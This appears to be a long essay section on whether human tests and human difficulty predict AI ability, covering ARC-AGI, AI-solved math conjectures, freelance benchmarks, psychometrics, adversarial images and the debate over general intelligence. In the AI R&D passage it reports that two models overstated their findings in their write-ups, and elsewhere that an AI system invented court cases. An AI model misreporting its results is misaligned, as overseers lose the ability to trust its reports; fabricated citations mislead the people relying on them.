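The ARC-AGI puzzles began with tasks that ordinary people can do without training, rather than with professional work as METR did. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 as part of a theory that treats intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the first grid might contain a green outline with an empty space inside, and the second might have that space filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

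For about five years, these puzzles fitted Moravec's paradox because they were easy for people and hard for machines. Early language models got almost none of them right. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem step by step before answering, scored 76%.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combined several rules or changed the rules depending on context. Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on about 400 members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. An average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried. Language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning scored zero at first, and the best reasoning models scored only a few per cent.

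"Easy for people" therefore meant that some ordinary people could solve each puzzle, not that nearly everyone could solve them all. Even so, the gap between people and machines was very large, and it closed quickly. ddxgz wrote in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that by spring 2026 the second version was "almost saturated", meaning the best systems were near the top score.

The third version replaced the grids with simple games. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the puzzles, launched it in March. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players have to try things out, discover what counts as winning, and use what they have learned on harder levels. At the launch, ARC Prize reported that people scored 100% and frontier AI, the most advanced models of the time, scored 0.26%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, soon scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

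Those scores are already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 and quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model "a meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar environments and in learning efficiently how to do so. Results on the games also depend on how much information a model retains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between a set-up in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects and one that also preserves its earlier reasoning.

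According to The Decoder, Chollet believes any true AGI will eventually solve the third version of ARC-AGI, because normal people can. This is a fair demand on a system that is supposed to match people. The puzzles can't be used to estimate how well human and machine difficulty agree overall, because the designers chose ones on which the two disagree. They do show that a task people find easy can be nearly impossible for machines that pass professional exams. That gap can close quickly, as ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible for machines to nearly solved in about a year.

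### Famous conjectures and freelance jobs

The other end of the human ranking contains problems that the best specialists have failed to solve for decades. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao placed deep conjectures beyond fully autonomous AI, but thought it "very plausible" that AI would soon greatly assist mathematicians with them. Progress was faster than that. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. The computing for each solution cost no more than about $2,000.

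According to a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people chose the problems and used the model to prepare the manuscripts. But the model found the solutions, which people had been unable to do.

A list of successes can't show how difficult such problems are for AI in general. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems attempted, and noted that it had failed on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

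A list compiled by a fixed rule is better evidence because it includes failures as well as successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 mentioned most often, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

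Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false. A computer can sometimes find one by searching through enough cases, while a proof has to cover every case, but the AI results did not come mainly from problems that could be settled this way. How often papers mention a problem measures its fame more directly than its difficulty, but a famous problem that has stayed open for decades is hard for people by almost any measure.

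AI performance on everyday professional work lagged behind. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI systems real freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. Judges then decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best system at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

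Most of those projects take a professional less than a working week. If human time measured difficulty equally well in every field, a model with a horizon of about a week should complete more than half of them, yet GPT-6 Astra completed about a fifth. Some of the gap may arise because one test requires satisfying a client and the other requires passing an automatic check, but clients' standards are part of what makes freelance work difficult.

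Models have also been uneven at AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

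Within a single field, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for machines. Longer software tasks are harder for models, and in mathematics, machines mastered school exercises and contest problems before they settled famous conjectures. However, a model can still fail a particular task that people find easy. The tendency is weak in office work, where task length is the only aspect of human difficulty that anyone has measured on a large scale.

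Across fields, the difficulty of a task for people predicts its difficulty for AI very poorly. In 2026 AI resolved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, in the same months that it failed at most freelance projects and could not design a useful test for METR. Almost nobody can solve such math problems, while many trained people do freelance projects or design tests for a living, so a ranking based on human difficulty would have predicted the opposite results.

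Whether a computer can check the answer explains this order better, as Narayanan's point about verifiers would suggest. A computer can check code and proofs, but not whether a client is satisfied or a research question is well chosen. Epoch AI's test complicates this explanation, because a computer can measure how much a training method improves a model. But each measurement requires an expensive experiment, so a model can't practise on millions of them as it can on mathematical problems.

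## What success on a human test shows about a machine

When a law graduate passes the bar exam, an employer can infer that the graduate can probably follow a meeting, summarise a phone call and notice when two documents contradict each other, although the exam tested none of these things. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but its score supports the same expectations only if the reasons for them apply to GPT-4 too.

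### How one mental test predicts another

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many cultures and kinds of test (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). They measure it with a correlation, which is 0 when one score doesn't help predict another and 1 when it predicts the other perfectly. The average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). At a correlation of 0.5, if someone beats 84% of people on a vocabulary test, the best guess is that they will beat about 69% on a test of spatial reasoning.

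Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many scores. Psychologists who apply it to people's mental test scores usually find one large quantity, the g factor, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. They disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that scores could correlate merely because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and throw well, though no single organ explains all three.

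Employers and schools can use the correlations without settling this dispute, as long as the next person they test resembles the people in whom psychologists found them. A machine does not, and digit span, the test in McCarthy's example, shows what can go wrong. An examiner reads out random digits, and the person immediately repeats them in order. Most adults can manage about seven. Psychologists relate a score to the ability behind it with an equation such as this one:

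X = α + λξ + ε

Here *X* is the score, ξ (xi) is the ability, and ε (epsilon) is chance variation. The other two numbers come from testing people. The average person's score is α (alpha), and the loading, λ (lambda), is how much the score rises with each standard deviation of ability, a common unit of spread. If α is 7 digits and λ is 1 digit, a person who repeats 9 digits is probably about two standard deviations above average. A phone can store and repeat a million digits, so the same equation puts it 999,993 standard deviations above the average person.

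The arithmetic is correct, but the equation describes people. To use it for phones too, we would need measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each group that takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Position* as the condition that test takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists use this condition to check, for example, whether a test is fair to people who aren't native speakers of its language. Digit span clearly fails it for people and phones, since a phone with no reasoning ability gets a better score than any person.

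Language models have no standard digit-span test. Ilić and Gignac suggest that a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, might serve as a rough substitute. But a model asked to repeat digits copies them from its context window, while a person has to hold them in memory.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar difference with another memory test. In the easy version, a token is hidden in one of eight boxes, and the player looks for it by opening one box at a time. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the player searches again. A good player avoids reopening boxes that can't contain the token. On a scale where 1 is perfect, eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting.

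The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on a harder version that showed the boxes only as a picture. Adding a written description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Eleven people is a small sample, but these gaps are large. A low score on this test suggests poor memory in a person, but GPT-5's low score reflected trouble working from a picture.

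### Chess and the moving goalposts

Chess is the most famous case of inferring general intelligence from a single skill. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They had good reason to think so, because people use many abilities to play chess, and it was natural to assume that a machine would need them all too. Chollet quotes Newell's 1973 list of these abilities, which includes planning, evaluation, perception, memory and several kinds of learning.

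The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter based a prediction on this assumption in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and if invited to play, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by search. A program of this kind tries its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several turns. It scores each resulting position, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move that leaves it best off. Chollet writes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program but little or nothing about human thought, and that neither the program nor the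 knowledge behind it was useful beyond similar board games.

After that, few people treated chess as a test of intelligence. Some writers see this as an example of the "AI effect", in which critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described "a chorus of critics" saying "that's not thinking" each time a program mastered something new. He also quotes a writer named Reed, who objected that a person who beat the world chess champion would be considered very bright.

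Chollet replies that we are right to treat the person and the program differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would also have worked for law or carpentry. The person's skill is therefore evidence of that ability. Deep Blue never learned chess in that way, because engineers used their own general intelligence to put the skill into it.

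I find no way to call the retreat from chess dishonest on these facts, and Hofstadter's guess makes that especially clear.

He had made a prediction that could be proved false, and Deep Blue proved it false by winning without general intelligence. After that, winning was no longer evidence of general intelligence. It is fairer to accuse critics of moving the goalposts when they can't name the mistaken assumption that a machine's success exposed, or when they think of their objection only after the machine has passed. French and Hayes and Ford published their objections to the Turing test decades before GPT-4.5 passed it, so people who share those objections are not moving the goalposts.

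Deep Blue is an easy case because its makers programmed it by hand. Most AI systems now learn, but Chollet argues that learning a skill doesn't show intelligence either if the system needed enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet later builds this point into a formal measure of intelligence, which rates systems higher if they need less practice to learn.

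A language model that passes the bar exam may likewise have read far more law than any graduate, including past exam questions. But Chollet goes too far in claiming that skill at a single task can never demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new skills. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the system could not have memorised the proof from its training data. The proof does not show, however, how well the system would do outside mathematics.

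### Whether scores correlate across AI models

If AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, a single score might predict a model's other abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, looked for this pattern in 29 language models and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than in people. Three factors described the results better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next piece of text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text less well, so improving one ability may have harmed another. The researchers acknowledged that, with so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

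Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, of 591 models and 12 tests, and found that a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, well above the 40 to 50% typical of people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Part of the difference from people may come from the tests, which were more alike than those in a full human test battery and included nothing on spatial ability. They were also very long, and long tests give more consistent scores. On the shorter tests alone, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

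Both studies covered models that are now old. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined newer benchmarks and found one main dimension that accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second dimension was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that ranked high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

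A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark will probably beat them on others, but this correlation may not have the same cause as the correlation between people's test scores. Across a primary school, children with bigger feet spell better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Similarly, newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart makes correlations look stronger.

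Krakauer measured how much of the pattern comes from this improvement over time. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. He then estimated each model's scores from its release date and analysed only the differences between the actual and estimated scores. One factor still accounted for 77% of the variation in those differences, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

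Krakauer gives other reasons for caution. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text, so they are less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers watch and work to raise those scores. He finds signs that the general factor weakened after developers began building models specialised for reasoning, but the latest period in that comparison includes only four models.

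Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and models improve at all of them together only because developers pay for work on each. Epoch AI takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

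The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. A high score on existing benchmarks is good evidence of how a model will perform on such a task in the deep world, but very weak evidence in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have been in their training data. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what that data contained.

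### The call to stop using human tests

Even a strong general factor among models would not show that a model's score means what the same score means in a person. Height correlates with weight in both dogs and people, but a dog and a person of the same height can have very different weights. To compare models with people, researchers need a test that measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. This property is called measurement invariance, and Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers have rarely checked for it. They call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. They compare using a human test on a model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

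The researchers' own check used a personality questionnaire. One item, which psychologists use to measure open-mindedness, asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, which means the trait accounted for 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

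This result concerns one old model and treats its repeated answers as if they came from a population, a choice the researchers admit is open to dispute. Exam scores might also transfer better, because exams test ability rather than personality. The experiment still shows why similar averages are weak evidence. In many personality questionnaires, agreeing with some items raises the score for a trait and agreeing with others lowers it. A model that always gives the same answer will therefore score near the middle of the scale, where most people's averages also lie.

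With tests of ability, the risk is more practical. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. An employer would be astonished if a graduate who had passed the bar exam did this, but the exam isn't designed to detect it, because human candidates so rarely invent cases. IQ tests have the same limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can beat the average person on these tests, but that the scores have at best been shown to correlate with wider abilities only in humans.

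Anyone designing a test for AI would need to define the group it applies to. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and nobody knows what a representative sample would be. AI researchers do have an advantage over psychologists in that they can change a model's training data, or reorder the answers to a question, and see what happens.

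The call to stop using human tests on machines is too broad if taken literally. If a hospital wants to know whether a model can answer the questions on a medical licensing exam, the exam is the right test. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Their argument is strongest against treating a model's score as a measure of a human trait and assuming that it predicts everything the trait would predict in a person.

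### When a failure is not a missing ability

People make the opposite mistake when they take a machine's failure as proof that it lacks an ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) distinguishes what someone does on a particular occasion (performance) from what they are capable of (competence). A fluent French speaker may fail a French listening test because the loudspeaker is broken. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises Firestone as arguing that differences in how researchers test people and machines can hide competence in the same way.

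The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias that lead people to underestimate a model. One is to overlook an incidental obstacle that kept the model from using an ability it has. The other is to deny that the model has an ability, even when it performs well, because it works differently from a person.

The answer format can be an incidental obstacle. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models pattern puzzles made of letters and symbols. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 when the models chose from eight options (56% against 54%), but much lower when they had to write out the answer (38.5% against 60.5%).

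A study of grammar shows how unequal preparation can make a comparison between people and machines misleading. In "The keys that the man with the dogs holds are rusty", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" and "dogs" come in between. Writers can nest such phrases until the sentence becomes very hard to follow. Earlier research found that people handled these nested structures more reliably than language models did. Andrew Lampinen (2024) noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither.

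Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, much less material than people had received in training. The models then did better than the people had, and they also handled sentences more deeply nested than any in the human experiment. When he reanalyzed the human results, he found that people may have initially done no better than chance on the hardest sentences. The models' apparent lack of ability was at least partly a lack of practice at the task.

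A perfectly equal comparison is probably impossible, since a language model has been trained on far more sentences than anyone could read in a lifetime. Researchers can also give a model too much help, by rewriting a prompt until it gives away the answer. Lampinen's comparison largely avoids this problem because the models got less help than the people did.

Sometimes the answer key is at fault. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, humour and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only about 70% of the time. One item asked how supportive it is to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, so a model that agreed with most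 people would have been marked wrong.

### Pictures that fool machines

Adversarial images are some of the most striking evidence that machines lack understanding. An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "dog" or "cat" to pictures. Someone who can inspect the program can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect its answer, then slightly change many pixels at once to push it toward a wrong one. A picture of a dog altered this way still looks like a dog to a person, but the program labels it a cat.

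In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that image classifiers had not learned the real concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front, because the programs worked on ordinary pictures but failed on unusual ones. The argument is that if a classifier had learned the concept of a dog, its answer would not be affected by changes too small for a person to see.

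Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation in 2019. They altered pictures slightly so that an existing classifier mislabelled each one, then trained a new classifier on only these pictures and their wrong labels. To a person, the training data would have seemed full of mistakes, because a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". The new classifier still did well on unaltered photographs.

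The second classifier could have learned to recognise real cats from those pictures only if the tiny alterations contained patterns also found in real photographs of cats. The original classifier had therefore been responding to information that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who argue more generally that AI is a "strange" form of intelligence, conclude that the classifiers respond reasonably but by an alien process. They compare adversarial images with optical illusions. People see two equal lines as different lengths when arrowheads at the ends point in different directions, yet nobody concludes that people lack intelligence or don't understand length.

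Comparing adversarial images to optical illusions answers the claim that one absurd mistake proves a lack of understanding, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on the machine. Optical illusions are familiar, most people see the same ones, and they can be checked with a ruler. An attacker can produce adversarial images on demand, and a person checking them sees nothing wrong. An invisible pattern may carry real information about photographs of cats and still be unsafe for a security camera to depend on.

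Odd failures also matter when nobody is attacking the system. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average score although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 insurance claims and get 10 wrong, and a supervisor has time to check only the 100 claims that look hardest. The supervisor will catch all of the first system's errors if they are among those 100, but only about one of the second system's errors if they are scattered at random.

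Some systems are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In Haznitrama and colleagues' test with the hidden token, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Its better runs suggest that it had more of the ability than its average implies, but a company deciding whether to use it would have to plan for the worse runs.

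## Whether human intelligence is general

According to premise 1 of the single-example argument, the human mind is a working example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denied this on a podcast in December 2025 and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors argued the case at length in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues.

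If LeCun is right, we have no example of general intelligence at all, and the human standard measures machines against a specialist.

### Problems nobody thinks of

LeCun's main argument is that human intelligence seems general to us because we can deal with the problems we think of, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

It is hard to give an example of a problem that humans can't imagine, since anyone who describes one has imagined it. LeCun has tried, in an interview that *Human ≠ AGI* quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in a newborn baby and rejoined them in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive the same information as before. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying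 signals from neighbouring points. A program that assumed nothing about which inputs were neighbours would learn equally well from either order. It would probably need far more examples than a child with normal eyes, though, because that child's brain benefits greatly from the assumption.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the case for calling human intelligence general is circular. Some people call it general because an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle small objects and think abstractly. Others call it general because humanity can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Both groups, according to the paper, define "general" by what people do and then find that people fit the definition. The same reasoning would make dolphin intelligence general if the definition were based on what dolphins do.

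The charge works against definitions of AGI that simply list human abilities, but less well against people who point to what humans have learned since they evolved. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that we adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to address, yet our distant ancestors never had to solve equations or land spacecraft. Goldfeder's group could reply that mathematics and engineering reuse older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. That is probably true, but it would be strange to call those abilities narrow when people can also use them to build spacecraft.

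Their best-known example is Magnus Carlsen. They consider him good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are fairly easy to write play far better. LeCun explains that people don't have the memory for the search that strong play requires. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he draws the same lesson from a $30 gadget that can beat most people at chess.

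This shows that human ability at chess is far below what is possible, but not that human ability is narrow. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still an all-rounder. Carlsen can also hold a conversation, cook a meal and find his way around an unfamiliar city, and the gadget can't do any of these.

### What a brain could learn in principle

Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He bases his own claim on Turing machines, which are imaginary computers. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate all the others, given their rules and enough time and memory. Hassabis considers the human brain an approximate Turing machine, so it could in principle learn anything computable. He thinks AI models are approximate Turing machines too.

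Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, it is beside the point, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program's instructions one by one, but would be too slow to finish some programs in a lifetime. Moravec estimated that matching one second of the retina's work takes a billion instructions. At one instruction a second, without sleep, a person would need about 32 years to do this by hand, and would complete less than four seconds of the retina's work in a life of 120 years.

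Being a Turing machine is also too common to be a mark of intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s would qualify if it had enough memory. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, notes that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does, and could well be much less intelligent as a result. Hassabis's argument also depends on the brain being able to learn to solve a problem, which is different from following a program someone else wrote.

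His other argument is stronger. In the conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, he stresses that people can learn almost anything because they build tools to help them. He is less impressed that computers beat Carlsen than that people invented chess. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither can do what the other does, but people have flown faster and dived deeper than both in machines they designed.

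Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether tools count. LeCun judges the unaided brain, which is bad at chess, while Hassabis includes everything the brain can invent, such as the $30 gadget. This gives people a much wider range of abilities, but it credits one mind with the work of a whole civilisation, such as jet aircraft, which no individual could build alone.

### No free lunch

LeCun and Hassabis both accept the no-free-lunch theorem, and LeCun thinks it rules out general intelligence. The smallest useful case has three inputs with a yes-or-no answer for each, such as whether each of three berries is sweet. There are eight possible patterns of answers. A learner tastes the first two berries and has to guess whether the third is sweet.

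One learner, the copycat, guesses that the third berry is like the second. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite.

| First berry sweet? | Second? | Third? | Copycat | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
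| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. No method can do better, because two patterns always fit the berries already tasted, and they disagree about the third berry. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that no learner does better on new cases than random guessing when its results are averaged over every possible way of assigning the answers.

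The average treats all eight patterns as equally likely, but the berries on a real bush tend to be alike. Suppose all three are sweet 35% of the time, all three are sour 35% of the time, and each of the other six patterns occurs 5% of the time. The copycat is then right 80% of the time and the contrarian 20%.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that treating every pattern as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight patterns are equally likely, the first two berries contain no information about the third, so no learner can use them to predict it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods beat others when simpler patterns count as more likely than complicated ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal likelihood absurd for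 any real situation.

Another version of the theorem doesn't depend on averages. As *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains, for every learner there is some task at which it fails and another learner succeeds. If a bush has two sweet berries followed by a sour one, the copycat will always be wrong about it and the contrarian will always be right. So no learner can be the best at every task, and Hassabis doesn't claim that one can. But this version doesn't establish how many tasks a good learner fails at, which could be one in a trillion or nearly all of them.

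LeCun believes that nearly everything is beyond human comprehension, because only a few things are simple by any measure and the rest are effectively random. In an earlier interview, *Yann LeCun* on the AI Podcast, he argued from the number of possible functions. If each of the million fibres from the eye is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A function that answers yes or no to each image can be chosen in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, and the brain could compute only a vanishingly small share of these functions.

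That is correct, but it is equally true of every computer. Most of these functions can't be described much more briefly than by listing every answer, and a list of 2^1,000,000 answers would not fit in the observable universe. By this count nothing is general, so the count can't show whether a person is more general than a pocket calculator.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems that actually come up have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them, and that neural networks are well suited to the structure they share. Hassabis gives the example of AlphaFold, which his company, Google DeepMind, developed. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. It could do this only because proteins don't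 fold at random.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also use AlphaFold as a favourite example of specialisation. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would ever match a specialist at either task. If the amount of energy is fixed, each extra task leaves less energy for the others, and an infinite number of tasks would leave none for any of them.

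This reasoning is sound if practice at one task doesn't help with another. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware shop, the grocery shop and work, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but a town with 20 places to visit has 190 pairs of places, and Beth can find her way between any of them because all the routes use the same streets.

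Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a network on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can do harm when they compete for the network's capacity. They note that many large models send each input to the specialised part of the network that suits it. They see this design as a concession to specialisation, but it could equally be a way to build a generalist, since a brain also has specialised regions.

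They want the field to drop AGI as its goal, and they require any replacement to be achievable, consistent and measurable. They argue that defining AGI by human abilities is inconsistent because human intelligence isn't general. They also argue that success at every computable task isn't achievable with finite resources, and that OpenAI's standard, the ability to do most economically valuable work, isn't measurable because testers would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

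One proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills.

Dropping the word "general" settles the complaint about consistency, and including useful tasks outside the human range improves on definitions limited to what people can do. But humans are still the standard, because a system counts as an SAI only if it can beat people at everything they do, a stricter requirement than in most definitions of AGI. The paper leaves open how to decide whether a task is useful, and the criteria it mentions, such as economic value, are human ones.

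Judging systems by how fast they learn also requires comparing different tasks. Suppose one system learns chess in a minute but never learns law, while another takes a year to learn each. Nobody can say which is more adaptable without deciding how much law and chess matter.

LeCun treats part of the dispute as a matter of vocabulary. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that he objects to the word "general". Hassabis accepts that every finite system has to specialise to some degree. In practice, though, Hassabis wants to build one system with the full human range, while Goldfeder and colleagues would rather build the best specialists and connect them where necessary.

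### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel are willing to speak of general intelligence, in the sense of using information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, but they deny that it can be measured on one scale. Many forecasts of AI assume such a scale, on which machines progress from narrow AI to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence.

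Where two systems fall on the scale depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, and another scores 50 and 80. The first system has the higher average, 70 to 60, if mathematics counts twice as much as handling objects, but the lower one, 60 to 65, if they count equally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are so many possible goals and environments, and so many reasonable ways to divide them up, that every choice of weights is arbitrary. The g factor doesn't solve the problem, because it describes how scores vary within one population.

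Almost all human plans would fail on the sea floor or in the middle of the sky, and nobody can dodge a ball while hovering. People don't usually take this as evidence against human intelligence. Someone who enters a self-driving car in a chess tournament and calls it stupid may be making the same sort of mistake as a dolphin that judges humans by their echolocation.

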